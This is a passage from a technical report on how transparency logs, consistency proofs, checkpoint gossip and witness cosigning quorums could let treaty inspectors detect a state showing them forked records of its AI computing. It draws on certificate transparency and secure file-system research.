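This argument assumes that the stated sizes of the two trees are correct. According to a note in the code of a Merkle tree library on docs.rs, which hosts documentation for Rust software, a successful check does not confirm the sizes, because more than one pair of sizes can fit the same proof. For example, the proof from four entries to seven contains only l, and the reader would do the same calculation if the newer log had five, six or eight entries. The operator therefore has to sign the size together with the root, so that it is at least committed to a number. A reader can check that number by downloading the hashes of all the entries and counting them.

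### What one reader can catch over time

An inspector who keeps her March checkpoint can detect any change to the entries it covers. If State A has tampered with them, it cannot produce a valid consistency proof between her checkpoint and its September one.

| What State A does after March | What happens in the tree |
|---|---|
| Deletes entry 1 | Entry 2 moves up into its place, and g changes |
| Alters entry 2 | c changes |
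| Swaps entries 0 and 1 | H(b, a) takes the place of H(a, b), and g changes |
| Inserts a run between entries 0 and 1 to make it look older | Every later entry moves down one place, and g changes |

State A can still put a false date on a new entry. If it added a run in August and dated it February, the consistency proof would be valid, because the entry is an addition. But the inspector can tell that the entry was not among the three her March checkpoint covers. She should therefore date entries by the checkpoints around them and treat the date on each entry as State A's claim.

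A consistency proof also doesn't show what happened between two checkpoints. If State A added an entry in April and removed it in August, an inspector who collected checkpoints only in March and September would find nothing wrong. The operator can rewrite recent entries freely until some reader holds a checkpoint that covers them. Checkpoints are small enough to send every day without a visit, which would cut the time available for rewriting from six months to a day.

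### Two valid proofs from one operator

In the example of sites X and Y, partners B and C both hold a checkpoint for the first four entries, with root k. State A then wrote two versions of entries 4 and 5, so the two trees first differ at the fifth entry. Suppose that a year later it adds the same seventh entry, a list of newly delivered chips, to both logs. Both partners ask for a consistency proof from size 4 to size 7.

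| | Partner B | Partner C |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 4 (site X) | 8 units | 1 unit |
| Entry 5 (site Y) | 1 unit | 8 units |
| Entry 6 (new chips) | Chip list | The same chip list |
| Node over entries 4 and 5 | i₁ | i₂ |
| Node over entries 4 to 6 | l₁ = H(i₁, j) | l₂ = H(i₂, j) |
| Proof from size 4 to size 7 | [l₁] | [l₂] |
| Check | H(k, l₁) = the root B received | H(k, l₂) = the root C received |

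Four is a power of two, so each partner starts from the root k that it already has, and the proof is a single hash. Both proofs are valid without any break in the hash function, because State A left the first four entries unchanged and only added a fifth, sixth and seventh to each partner's tree. Inclusion proofs also pass. If B asks for proof that 8 units at X are in the log, State A sends three hashes from B's tree, and C can get a proof for 1 unit at X from C's tree.

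A consistency proof would fail only between the two branches. Suppose C obtained B's six-entry checkpoint and asked State A to prove it consistent with C's own seven-entry checkpoint. State A would have to send a node that served as both i₁ and i₂. These are different hashes, so it would again need a collision. Normally nobody makes this request, because B asks only about B's checkpoints and C only about C's.

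Meiklejohn and colleagues define resistance to split views separately because, if readers talk only to the server, it can always keep a different log for each reader and run every operation on each log honestly. A better consistency proof would not help, because its inputs are two checkpoints and a list of hashes, not the checkpoints shown to other readers. Append-only security holds for each reader separately and does not guarantee that two readers have the same log.

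### Forked readers stay forked

Designers of file storage ran into this limit before certificate logs existed. Mazieres and Shasha (2002), in *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage*, observed that no system can guarantee that users will notice at once when a server misbehaves if they have only the server to rely on. They defined a weaker guarantee, fork consistency. If the server hides even one user's change from another user, the two will never see each other's changes again.

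Li, Krohn and colleagues built a working file system on this principle in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (2004). They were thinking of open-source projects that kept their code on servers run by others. In 2003 an intruder took over the Debian project's main code server, and the administrators stopped development for several days while they checked for damage by hand.

In the simplest version of the design, the server stores every read and write in order, and each user signs their own operation together with the entire history before it. Before each new operation, the user's software downloads the history and checks that it still contains the user's last operation. Suppose that Alice changes a file, the server hides the change from Bob, and Bob reads the old version. Alice has now signed a history that includes her change, and Bob has signed one without it. Neither history extends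 the other, and each user's software will accept only extensions of the history that user signed. To avoid detection, the server must never show either user any later operation by the other.

The finished system replaces the full history with a much shorter table of version numbers. Each user signs a list of the latest version number they know for every user. After the attack, Alice's list might be Alice 3, Bob 1, while Bob's is Alice 2, Bob 2. Each list has a higher number than the other for one user, which cannot happen on an honest server, so anyone who sees both lists can tell that the server has forked their histories.

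Li and colleagues called fork consistency "the strongest notion of integrity possible without on-line trusted parties", but it leaves one attack that users cannot detect. If Alice changes a file and goes offline before Bob arrives, and Bob doesn't know she was there, the server can discard her change and Bob has no reason to suspect it.

State A is in a similar position to the dishonest server. It has to keep B and C from seeing each other's checkpoints for as long as either partner has its old ones, because a single exchange would expose the fork.

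The treaty log is weaker than SUNDR in one respect, because in SUNDR the readers also write. Bob's signed read becomes part of the history that Alice downloads, so honest use of the file system spreads the evidence. In a treaty log only the state writes, so C would find no trace of a visit by B. State A can also hide recent entries from B for a while and show them later with a valid consistency proof, whereas in SUNDR such a delay causes a permanent fork as soon as the deceived user signs something.

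A treaty could copy the feature that makes SUNDR stronger. Each inspector would sign the checkpoint she received, and the state would have to add her signed acknowledgement to the log as the next entry and open it to every partner. C could then compare the root that B signed with its own. The state could not forge B's signature, but it could leave the acknowledgement out of C's log. C would notice the omission if it knew that B had visited. If B's visits were secret, C would be in the same position as Bob, who did not know that Alice had been online.

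### Handing the checkpoint to a successor

A consistency proof protects only someone who has the old checkpoint, so inspectors who retire, change jobs or go on leave have to pass theirs on. SUNDR's users have a smaller version of this problem when they move to another computer, because they have to bring their secret key and the version number of their last operation. The version number is enough because each user signs their own operations and would not sign two with the same number. In a treaty log, the state signs and can sign two different six-entry trees, so an inspector's successor needs the root as well as the size.

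Suppose B's first team left with the six-entry checkpoint, and the treaty now moves B's inspection right from site X to site Y. The log State A has shown B lists 1 unit at Y, but the chips there still hold traces of 8. A wants to show B's new team the log it has been showing C. Whether it can do so depends on what records the team brings from the first inspection.

| What the new team brings | What State A can show it without detection |
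|---|---|
| The six-entry checkpoint | Only logs that begin with the six entries B's first team was shown |
| The four-entry checkpoint | Any version of the later entries, including C's |
| The state's public key and nothing else | A new history from entry 0 onwards |
| A "six-entry checkpoint" that the state supplies on arrival | A new history from entry 0 onwards, because the state can sign a checkpoint to match it |

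The new team has the six-entry checkpoint and asks for a proof from size 6 to size 7. The valid proof, [i₁, j, k], leads to B's seven-entry root, and State A can't find one that leads to C's. State A must therefore admit to 1 unit at Y in its own log, and the team will catch the lie when it opens the chips.

If B's new team doesn't have the old checkpoint, State A can move the team to C's branch and discard B's. B and C could then compare their current checkpoints every day and find them identical. A fork is therefore permanent only if readers keep their old checkpoints. If B loses the only old checkpoint from its branch, it loses the evidence that there was a second log.

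B's inspectorate can avoid this by storing every checkpoint, including its signature, at headquarters. If headquarters kept only the size and the root, the new team could see that something was wrong but could not prove to others that State A had signed the earlier version. A partner's first team has no predecessor, so it must take its first checkpoint on trust or obtain it from another partner.

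### What a standard receipt proves

A state that wanted to start a log could use existing formats. In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for the internet, published a general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) as RFC 9943. The RFC, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), was written with software suppliers in mind, but the service it describes can record signed statements about anything. The issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which checks it against a published policy, adds it to a log and returns a receipt. If the content is sensitive, the issuer can submit a statement about its hash, which would suit a state that wanted to log salted commitments.

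The receipt is an inclusion proof with the service's signature on the root. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, a companion standard by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, describes how to check it. The reader computes a root from the statement and the proof, then checks the signature against that root. The standard recommends that the service leave the root out of the receipt, so that the reader's software has to compute it and cannot mistakenly accept a valid signature on a root that does not match the proof. The reader needs only the service's public key and can check the receipt without connecting to the service.

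A valid receipt proves that the service signed a log of a stated size with this statement at a stated position. Birkholz and colleagues warn that it does not prove that the statement is true or that the issuer registered all of its statements. They also say that readers cannot assume the log's order matches the order in which the issuers signed, unless the service's policy promises it. Receipts also reveal the log's length. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that holds only notices of security breaches, where each receipt shows how many breaches came before. An inspector with receipts from March and September would learn how many entries the state added in between, though the state could pad its log with dummy entries.

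The standard by Birkholz and colleagues requires the service's data structure to support "non-equivocation", meaning that the log has no forks and everyone with access sees the same statements in the same order. Whoever builds the service chooses how to achieve this, and may use trusted hardware, agreement among several computers, cryptographic evidence or some combination. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, while consistency proofs are optional. The standard does not cover the security review of particular data structures, or how participants learn of changes and notify each other.

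Steele and colleagues define proofs for the Merkle tree from the certificate specification, so State A could run a SCITT service on such a tree and fork it at entry 4. The fork would breach the standard, but B and C would each hold receipts with valid signatures and proofs, and each could replay the whole log it was given without finding a fault.

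## Can inspectors expose a split view by comparing what they were shown?

B's and C's six-entry checkpoints each pass every test that one partner can run alone. Comparing them exposes State A, because both carry its signature but their roots differ. Engineers call it gossip when readers exchange checkpoints to find out whether the operator showed them the same log. Comparing two checkpoints is easy, and most research on gossip has dealt with the harder job of getting them to the same place.

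### Comparing two checkpoints

Suppose C sends its latest checkpoint to B.

1. B checks both signatures against the public key in the treaty's annex and sets aside any checkpoint that fails.
2. If the two checkpoints give the same size, B compares the roots, which should be identical.
3. If the sizes differ, B asks State A for a consistency proof from the smaller log to the larger one and checks it.
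4. B also compares the dates, because a later checkpoint should never cover fewer entries than an earlier one.

The partners need to exchange only their latest checkpoints. Chuat and colleagues pointed out that a larger checkpoint exposes any fork that a smaller one would have, provided its holder has checked the two against each other.

If the roots differ at step 2, B can prove the split view with two signed roots for six entries, one computed from k and i₁ and the other from k and i₂. Anyone with State A's public key can confirm the contradiction without trusting B or C, since neither could have produced the signatures. Contradictory dates at step 4 are equally good evidence.

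If State A fails to supply a valid proof at step 3, B has only grounds for suspicion. Suppose C's checkpoint covers seven entries. State A cannot prove that C's log extends B's, so it will say that its server is down or send invalid hashes. The hashes in a consistency proof carry no signature, so an outsider cannot tell whether State A sent bad ones or B altered them. An honest operator's server can also go down, for example in a power cut. Chuat and colleagues therefore gave their software two kinds of alarm. A warning reports an unresponsive log or an invalid proof, and everyone who receives it must ask the log again before passing it on. An inconsistency message contains the contradictory signed checkpoints, which are enough for the recipient to stop trusting the log.

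State A could exploit this difference by never signing the same size for both partners. If it keeps an even number of entries in B's log and an odd number in C's, adding a dummy entry where necessary, every comparison ends at step 3 with a request that State A can refuse. The partners can avoid this by storing the hash of every entry. From the hashes of its seven entries, C can compute the root of the first six, which is H(k, i₂). State A can't disown those seven hashes, because they hash to the seven-entry root that it signed. B's signed root for six entries is H(k, i₁), so the partners can prove the split view without State A's help.

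A treaty could also require State A to sign exactly one checkpoint per month and to include the month's number in it. Two different checkpoints for the same month would then prove that State A had broken the rule, whatever their sizes. *Fortress* similarly treats two different roots that the server signed for the same period as proof of misbehaviour.

### Three ways to spread checkpoints on the web

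Chuat and colleagues proposed using ordinary web traffic to carry the checkpoints. A browser attaches its checkpoint to a request it is already sending to a website, the web server answers with a checkpoint it got from earlier visitors, and both sides compare the two. They simulated a year of traffic in 112 countries, with one in a thousand internet users (about 2.46 million people) and 287 popular websites taking part. The simulated log signed a new checkpoint every two hours.

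In one version tested, participants exchange bare checkpoints and ask the log for a proof whenever the sizes differ. This added 8.58 connections to the log for every 100 secure connections that participating browsers made. In the other version, each message contains two checkpoints and the proof that links them, which cut the added connections to about 6 for every 100,000. Fewer proof requests also improve security, because an operator that sees who requests proofs can work out who is comparing checkpoints and attack somebody else.

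On average, about 74 percent of participating browsers held a checkpoint less than a day old in the first version, and 70 percent in the second. Without gossip, the figure was below 22 percent for browsers that contact the log only when they encounter a new certificate. The second version still reached 64 percent when google.com was the only participating website. The traffic model was based on one day's records from a Swiss academic network, so it may miss people who rarely go online.

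The IETF considered a standard, *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2015), which proposed three mechanisms. The 2018 version by Nordberg and colleagues kept all three. In STH Pollination, browsers leave checkpoints with web servers and pick up those left by other browsers, much as in Chuat and colleagues' scheme. In SCT Feedback, a browser returns a site's signed timestamps to that site, which passes them to auditors. This reveals nothing new to the site's operator, who can already see that the browser visited. In a Trusted Auditor Relationship, the browser reports directly to an auditor that the user trusts with their browsing history.

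Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip*, moved the checking from the browser to the network. If browsers fetch checkpoints without encryption, a router can copy each one that passes through. A separate computer then asks the log to prove that the copies are consistent with its current checkpoint. It sends these requests by a route that the log cannot link to the router, such as an anonymity network, so a dishonest log does not know which of its versions to answer from.

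The log's operator must also not find out which routers are copying checkpoints, or it will attack only browsers behind the others. An attacker could flood a router with checkpoints and measure the delay, so Dahlberg and colleagues tested whether copying slowed the equipment down. A programmable circuit board showed no slowdown on ordinary checkpoint traffic at 10 gigabits per second. A Linux machine using a single processor core did slow down, and they concluded that it would need five cores to keep up at that speed.

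To estimate coverage, they traced routes to two log servers for 20 days from about 3,500 networks, which together represent 40 percent of the older (IPv4) internet address space. If the 32 largest networks had copied checkpoints, they would have covered the routes from 58.1 percent of the measured addresses to a log at NORDUnet, the Nordic research network, but from only 31.6 percent to Google, whose servers are closer to most users. Routes rarely changed, so a log operator who found an uncovered victim could have deceived that victim for at least 20 days. If the attacker controls the victim's whole connection, comparing checkpoints afterward will not help, which is one argument for having independent witnesses sign a checkpoint before anyone accepts it.

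### Why browsers did not adopt gossip

In 2018 Dahlberg and colleagues quoted an assessment that gossip had "next to no deployment in the wild". The IETF's steering group later marked the draft *Gossiping in CT* as dead, and it expired, according to its document history. In 2026 Treitz described the exchange of checkpoints as deprecated and never implemented.

Browsers have no standard way to contact one another, and many sit behind home routers and firewalls that block incoming connections. Relaying checkpoints through websites would have required both browser makers and website owners to change their software. An HTTP header that could carry reports through web servers is now deprecated.

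Sharing checkpoints raised fewer privacy concerns than sharing certificates, because a checkpoint that everyone receives reveals nothing about its holder. A log could still track people by signing a slightly different checkpoint for each of them, so the rules for logs limit how many checkpoints a log may issue per day.

Browser makers also had a simpler defence, which was to accept only logs from a short list of operators. The lists Treitz examined have seven or eight operators. An attacker needs timestamps from two of them, so users are safe only if no more than one would cooperate.

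Chrome went further and began to check whether logs kept their promises. Google's *Opt-in SCT Auditing* explains that a browser asking a log whether it contains a certificate would reveal the user's browsing history to the log. Chrome instead sends a sample of certificates and timestamps to Google, which looks for them in the logs. *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) reported that people who had turned on Enhanced Safe Browsing, an optional security setting, had been sharing such samples since version 90.

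Chrome had extended the scheme beyond users who opt in by October 2023, according to DeBlasio's reply in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*, though Treitz treats it as opt-in. With the default settings, Chrome picks a small share of connections and sends Google a query vague enough to match many timestamps. Chrome does no auditing for people who have turned off Safe Browsing.

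This auditing has caught real omissions. In *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, a 2024 discussion opened by Lehmkuhl, Chrome engineer Thompson wrote that a sampling rate of one in 10,000 had worked well and had detected timestamps for certificates that were missing from the logs. An operator's mistake can cause such omissions as easily as an attack can.

Treitz gives the chance of detection as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that Chrome audits any one use of a false certificate and n is the number of uses. If Chrome audits one use in 10,000, it has a 63 percent chance of detecting a certificate used on 10,000 connections, but a 0.2 percent chance of detecting one used on 20 connections to a single victim. Sampling on the web therefore protects large groups of users much better than individuals.

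### What checkpoints reveal and what they leave hidden

Gossip and auditing give the monitor different information. Treitz, working with Künnemann, compared the two using Tamarin, a program that either proves a property of a protocol or finds an attack on it. The model's attacker can read, change and replay any message on the network but cannot break the cryptography. Treitz tested for accountability, which requires that when a browser accepts a false certificate, the checks identify every party that caused it to do so and blame no one innocent.

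| What browsers send to an honest monitor | Does the monitor catch a log that hides an entry? | Can it identify who issued a false certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| Checkpoints (gossip) | Yes | No |
| Certificates and timestamps (auditing) | Yes | Yes |

With gossip, a browser passes its checkpoint to the monitor, which asks the log to prove that its current version extends that checkpoint. A forked log cannot do this, so the monitor correctly blames it. But the monitor doesn't have the certificate, because the log refuses to disclose the entries behind the browser's checkpoint. The certificate may have been genuine, since a log can create the same contradiction around a genuine certificate. With auditing, the monitor receives the certificate from the browser, so the log cannot withhold it.

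These results assume that the monitor is honest and knows from the website's owner which certificates are genuine. The results also assume that inclusion and consistency proofs work, which other researchers have examined separately. In the gossip version, the browser must already have checked that its certificate is covered by the checkpoint it passes on. The monitor also needs a secure connection to the log, because otherwise an attacker could replay an old answer from an honest log and make that log look dishonest. For the same reason, treaty partners should request proofs over a connection that they know ends at State A's server.

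If B and C exchange only checkpoints, they learn, like Treitz's gossiping monitor, that State A forked its log, but not that it did so to hide 7 units of training from each of them. To find the disputed entries, they can compare hashes down the tree. Node k is the same in both logs, but l differs, then i, then e, the hash of entry 4. A log with 3.65 million entries would take about 22 steps. B and C can't learn the contents from the hashes, because the operator salts each entry. State A could frustrate the search by using different salts in the two logs, so that even entries with the same contents would have different hashes.

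B and C will therefore probably have to show each other some entries. B can produce the entry for site X, its salt and the inclusion proof, which together lead to a root that State A signed, and C can do the same with its version. One entry lists 8 units and the other lists 1. A state that agrees to inspections might reasonably object to partners sharing everything they learn. A treaty could address this by allowing partners to exchange checkpoints at any time, but entries only after two checkpoints have contradicted each other.

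Treitz also considered a monitor that receives a false certificate and does nothing about it, which Treitz calls sleeping on it. Browsers could demand a signed receipt from the monitor for each report. If the false certificate later came to light, the receipt would show that the monitor had known. With these receipts, Treitz no longer had to assume in the analysis that anyone was honest, but they are Treitz's own extension and no browser uses them.

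### When the operator carries the messages

An inspector still inside State A may have to send her messages over the state's own network. *Fortress* addresses the same problem in messaging services. If Bob signs the root he received, and Alice already has the key that verifies his signature, the server cannot alter his note on the way. But people replace their phones and lose their keys, and the server can then give Alice a false key for Bob and sign notes in his name. A public log of keys would expose the false key, unless the server showed a split view of that log as well.

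*Fortress* explains why some simple repairs fail. Bob could contact everyone he knows each time he changed phones, but few people would do so. He could instead meet one friend, who would vouch for his new key so that others could accept it. But then a server with a single stolen key could vouch for a false key, use that one to vouch for another, and so on through the network.

The scheme requires a majority. In each numbered period, the server sends every user a signed root of its key directory. Each user signs the root they received and has the server forward it to their contacts and their contacts' contacts. If two users hold different roots for the same period, the server's signatures on both prove that it showed them different directories.

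A user with a new phone meets or calls one contact, who passes on the recent roots and everyone's keys. The user's other contacts accept the new key only after more than half of the user's contacts have signed a root that includes it. The server can still drop a message, but when one goes missing, the two users call each other directly.

Under the paper's assumptions, four periods after any given period, either all honest users have the same data for that period or someone has published proof of the server's misbehavior. If the server is honest, users need to make calls only when they replace a phone.

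Those assumptions are demanding. Everyone must be online in every period, and the periods must be synchronised. The network of contacts must never change, and each person must have the same number of direct contacts. All users must begin with the correct keys, and nobody may replace a phone twice within five periods. The attacker must be unable to intercept direct calls or to steal the keys of more than one person in any neighbourhood of contacts. *Fortress* presents its scheme as a first demonstration that this is possible, not as ready to deploy.

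Treaty inspectors need less than this. B and C can exchange their inspectors' keys at home before anyone travels, and State A then cannot forge a note from either team, only block it. An inspector who loses a device can get a replacement from an embassy. The majority rule would be of little use with two partners, because there is nobody else to vouch. The treatment of missing notes is worth borrowing, though. If B's note does not arrive on the agreed day, C should contact B by another route rather than assume that the network is slow.

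### Comparing checkpoints between governments

Most of the obstacles to comparing checkpoints on the web don't apply to governments. B and C know each other and already have communication channels that State A does not run. Comparing checkpoints doesn't expose anyone's browsing history or require new software. A SHA-256 root is 64 hexadecimal characters, so two officials could compare roots by telephone and send the signatures afterwards. Five partners would need ten calls for every pair to compare.

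Even haphazard contact would expose a fork quickly. Suppose B and C each have three inspection teams, so there are nine ways to pair a team from B with one from C. Assume each pair independently has a 10 percent chance of comparing checkpoints each month. The probability that State A escapes detection is 0.9⁹, or 39 percent, over one month and 0.9⁵⁴, or about 0.3 percent, over six. On average, State A would be caught in the second month.

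This is Treitz's detection formula, with pairs of teams in place of audited certificates. The 10 percent figure is invented, and the result is sensitive to anything that gives teams fewer opportunities to compare what they were shown.

| Situation over six months | Chances to compare | Chance that State A escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams a side, all free to talk | 54 | 0.3 percent |
| B forbids two of its three teams to talk | 18 | 15 percent |
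| No contact between B and C for the first five months | 9 | 39 percent |
| One liaison office on each side does all the comparing | 6 | 53 percent |
| B shares nothing | 0 | 100 percent |

State A could interrupt the comparisons by cutting off its visitors' communications. Teams that go home after a week would lose little, but resident inspectors could be isolated for months. A quarrel between B and C could stop the comparisons for even longer. If B and C suspend contact during a crisis, State A knows it can fork its log with little risk until they resume. If they keep every checkpoint, they can still detect the fork later, because it is as visible in old checkpoints as in new ones, but by then State A may have finished the run it was hiding.

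The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that the pairs are independent, because a single instruction from B's ministry can silence all nine. If there is a one in five chance that B has given that instruction, State A's chance of escaping detection is slightly over 20 percent, and more inspection teams would not bring it below 20 percent.

B might keep quiet because it is State A's ally, or because it is breaking the cap itself and doesn't want to start a dispute about compliance. It might also use the contradiction privately to win a concession from State A. C can prevent that by insisting that both sides send their checkpoints at the same moment, so that neither learns of a fork without the other.

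A simultaneous exchange would not protect C from a partner cooperating with State A. B cannot forge State A's signature, but State A can give B a genuine copy of the checkpoint it gave C, so the checkpoint B sends to C will match. C can therefore rely on a match only if B honestly passes on what its own inspectors received, just as Treitz's results hold only for an honest monitor.

Adding partners does not necessarily help either. Suppose D and E join the treaty and both compare checkpoints with C every week. If B never compares with any of them, State A can show one log to B and another to C, D and E, whose checkpoints will all match. State A can choose which partners see which log, so it will show different logs only to partners who do not compare checkpoints with each other.

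## How many witnesses does it take to prevent a split view?

Partners B and C compare checkpoints only after each has accepted one from State A, and a quarrel between them can delay the comparison for months. Witnesses check each checkpoint before anyone accepts it. A witness is an independent party that stores the last checkpoint it saw from a log and asks for a consistency proof between that checkpoint and each new one. If the proof is valid, the witness adds its own signature, called a cosignature. Inspectors carry the witnesses' public keys and refuse any checkpoint with fewer cosignatures than a required number, called the quorum.

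To give B and C different histories, State A would now need a quorum of witnesses for each. An honest witness that has signed B's six-entry checkpoint will not sign C's, because the roots differ. It also won't sign any later checkpoint from C's branch, because A can't prove that the checkpoint extends B's. If A can't find enough witnesses for both branches, it has to keep a single log, and then it can't hide the excess computing at sites X and Y from both partners.

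An inspector can count cosignatures without contacting anybody. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) gives this as a main advantage over checking public logs, because an attacker who controls a victim's internet connection can block those checks indefinitely. If State A cuts off a resident inspector's contact with home, she can still use the keys she brought with her to check the cosignatures on any checkpoint State A gives her.

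### From the operator to the reader

The protocol Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed requires little of its witnesses, who never have to communicate with one another. Its first four steps take place whenever the operator signs a new checkpoint, and the last three whenever a reader wants one.

1. The operator sends the new checkpoint to every witness. It contains the root, the log's size, the time and the operator's signature, 112 bytes in all.
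2. Each witness that is online checks the signature and replies with the newest checkpoint it has stored for that log.
3. The operator sends a consistency proof from the stored checkpoint to the new one.
4. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new checkpoint. If it isn't, the witness can send both checkpoints and the failed proof to an auditor.
5. A reader asks the witnesses for their most recent checkpoints.
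6. Each witness that is online signs the checkpoints on its list and returns them.
7. The reader checks the operator's signature and the witness's signature on each. She accepts any checkpoint that a quorum of witnesses returned and keeps the newest. If none has a quorum, she asks again.

In step 2, the witness shows the operator which branch it is on, which would help State A send each witness the right continuation. On the mailing list of Sigsum, a log design with built-in witness cosigning, Niels Möller suggested reversing the order, so that the log must commit to a checkpoint before it learns which witness is asking. If State A had split ten honest witnesses between two branches, it would then have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing all ten branches correctly in the next round.

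### What two quorums must share

Suppose there are N witnesses and up to F of them will do whatever State A wants, including signing both branches or refusing to sign. Readers require Q cosignatures.

Two quorums contain 2Q signatures between them. Only N witnesses exist, so at least 2Q − N of them must have signed both checkpoints. All F dishonest witnesses could be in that overlap. To be sure that it also contains an honest one, readers need

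2Q − N ≥ F + 1, or Q ≥ (N + F + 1)/2.

Meiklejohn and colleagues proved this condition for their protocol. A second condition keeps the log moving. If the F dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, the others must be able to fill a quorum by themselves, so

Q ≤ N − F.

Both conditions can hold only if N is at least 3F + 1. Syta and colleagues noted that the same bound applies to any group of computers that must agree while some of them misbehave.

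With ten witnesses, of whom up to three may be dishonest, the lower and upper bounds on Q are both 7. State A's best attack is to have the three dishonest witnesses sign both branches and to split the seven honest ones 4 to 3. One branch then gets 3 + 4 = 7 cosignatures and the other gets 3 + 3 = 6, so readers reject the branch with 6.

Möller derived the same rule from the reader's side, by looking for the smallest quorum that prevents a split view whenever there are enough honest witnesses to fill it. That quorum is the first whole number above two-thirds of the witnesses, which is 3 for four witnesses and 6 for eight. He warned that a simple majority is too few. With a quorum of 5 out of 8, two dishonest witnesses can sign both branches while the other six split evenly, so each branch gets 5 cosignatures. He also noted that a panel needs at least four witnesses to reach its quorum with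 one missing.

A group might not fear forks and refusals equally. For ten witnesses, each possible quorum trades one risk for the other.

| Quorum out of ten | Witnesses who must collude to let a fork through | Witnesses who can stop the log by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

If readers require signatures from all ten witnesses, one honest witness is enough to prevent a split view, but the log halts if any witness's computer breaks.

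### Time and absent witnesses

Honest witnesses also go offline. Meiklejohn and colleagues showed that readers will keep receiving new checkpoints if each honest witness is online at least (Q + F)/N of the time. With ten witnesses, three of them dishonest, and a quorum of 7, that fraction is 1, so every honest witness would have to be online all the time. If the three dishonest witnesses refuse to sign and each of the other seven is online 99 percent of the time, a quorum is available on about 93 percent of attempts. Adding two honest witnesses and raising the quorum to 8 increases this to 99.7 percent, because one of the nine honest witnesses can then be offline.

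They simulated three kinds of deployment on one workstation, delaying each message by a tenth of a second to imitate a worldwide network.

| Setting | Witnesses | Assumed dishonest | Quorum | Assumed uptime | Time for a quorum to accept a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of many kinds sharing witnesses | 25 | 6 | 16 | 90 percent | 3.06 seconds |
| Messaging keys | 97 | 12 | 55 | 85 percent | 0.30 seconds |
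| Web certificates | 25 | 3 | 15 | 99 percent | 0.48 seconds |

Computing took a negligible part of this time, since a witness needs about six microseconds to check a consistency proof and 90 to sign. The first setting took longest because too few witnesses were online and willing at the first attempt, so the operator had to repeat its request. A reader took about 0.2 seconds to collect a checkpoint in every setting.

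Readers did not always find a quorum for the newest checkpoint, because a witness that was offline when a checkpoint arrived never received it. To find a checkpoint with a quorum for half of the logs, readers had to ask each witness for its last 16 checkpoints in the first setting, 10 in the second and 4 in the third. A state that signed a checkpoint once a month could resend it the next day to any witness that had missed it, so witnesses that refuse are a greater threat to a treaty than slow ones.

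### Five allies among twelve

Suppose a treaty names 12 witnesses, and five of them belong to governments allied with State A. Readers need a quorum of Q ≥ (12 + 5 + 1)/2 = 9 to rule out a fork. Only seven witnesses are independent of A, so the five allies can prevent any checkpoint from reaching the quorum by refusing to sign.

Lowering the quorum doesn't help. If the five allies sign both branches and A divides the other seven witnesses into four and three, the branches receive nine and eight cosignatures. Both branches meet a quorum of seven or eight. Only one meets a quorum of nine, but that quorum gives the allies a veto.

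State A could use that veto to avoid committing to an awkward record. If a checkpoint due in March would include the record, A's allies could stop signing in February, and A could blame them for the delay. The treaty might penalise a state that fails to submit checkpoints, but it could hardly penalise A for what other governments do.

One remedy is to exclude the allies. The remaining seven witnesses could tolerate two dishonest members with a quorum of 5. State A would probably object, because three of the seven could stall its log by refusing to sign, and some of them might be its rivals. The other remedy is to add neutral witnesses. With five allies on the panel, the rule requires 16 witnesses and a quorum of 11, so the treaty would need four more witnesses independent of A. Each additional ally would require two more independent witnesses.

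The negotiators also have to agree on what counts as one witness. The transparency.dev post *can i get a witness network* treats the organisation behind a group of witnesses as a single "reputational unit". Google's TrustFabric team runs all the witnesses in the network that the post describes, so they count as one unit. If a treaty counted machines instead, a government could add witnesses that it controls by buying more computers.

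### Readers who trust different witnesses

Rival blocs may not agree on a common panel, and with separate panels a split view can succeed even if every witness is honest. Suppose B chooses seven witnesses from its own bloc, C chooses seven from the other, and both require five cosignatures. State A can send one version of its log to B's witnesses and another to C's, then extend each one consistently. Each witness sees a single append-only log and finds no fault. B and C then hold checkpoints for different versions of the log, each with up to seven valid cosignatures.

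Möller described the same situation for a program that relies on a log and a monitor that watches it. If they trust entirely separate witnesses, the log could show each group of witnesses a different tree without anyone noticing. He called this "somewhat pathologic", but among governments that distrust each other's institutions, separate witnesses seem the most likely arrangement unless the treaty forbids them.

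Sharing a few witnesses isn't enough either. If B's and C's panels of seven have four members in common, B's quorum of five can consist of its three private witnesses and two of the shared ones, and C's can consist of its own three and the other two. With five in common, each quorum must include at least three of them, so at least one witness must be in both quorums. That protects the readers only if a witness in both quorums is honest. To withstand two dishonest witnesses, the panels have to be identical.

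*Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (Cachin and Tackmann, 2019) introduced quorum systems in which each participant decides which others it considers faulty, and built protocols for shared memory and broadcast on top of them. According to *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* (2025), any quorum of one participant and any quorum of another must share a member that at least one of the two believes to be correct. Each participant's choice of whom to trust must therefore be compatible with everyone else's. The condition protects only participants whose assumptions turn out to be true.

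B and C can meet this condition without trusting each other's witnesses if both accept a checkpoint only when it has five cosignatures from B's panel and five from C's. To show them a fork they would accept, State A would need at least three witnesses in each panel to sign both branches. Even if all seven of C's witnesses worked for A, the fork would fail as long as no more than two of B's did. The rule makes the log harder to fork but easier to stop, since three witnesses in either panel can stop it by refusing to sign. Syta and colleagues anticipated such rules when they suggested that a reader's test could weigh witnesses differently or sort them into groups.

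### Thousands of witnesses, or hidden ones

Having far more witnesses also limits the influence of any one bloc. With ordinary signatures, however, a reader has to receive and check one from each witness, so the work grows with the group. Syta and colleagues found that collecting individual signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, and that an older method that divides a secret among the signers became impractical beyond about 16.

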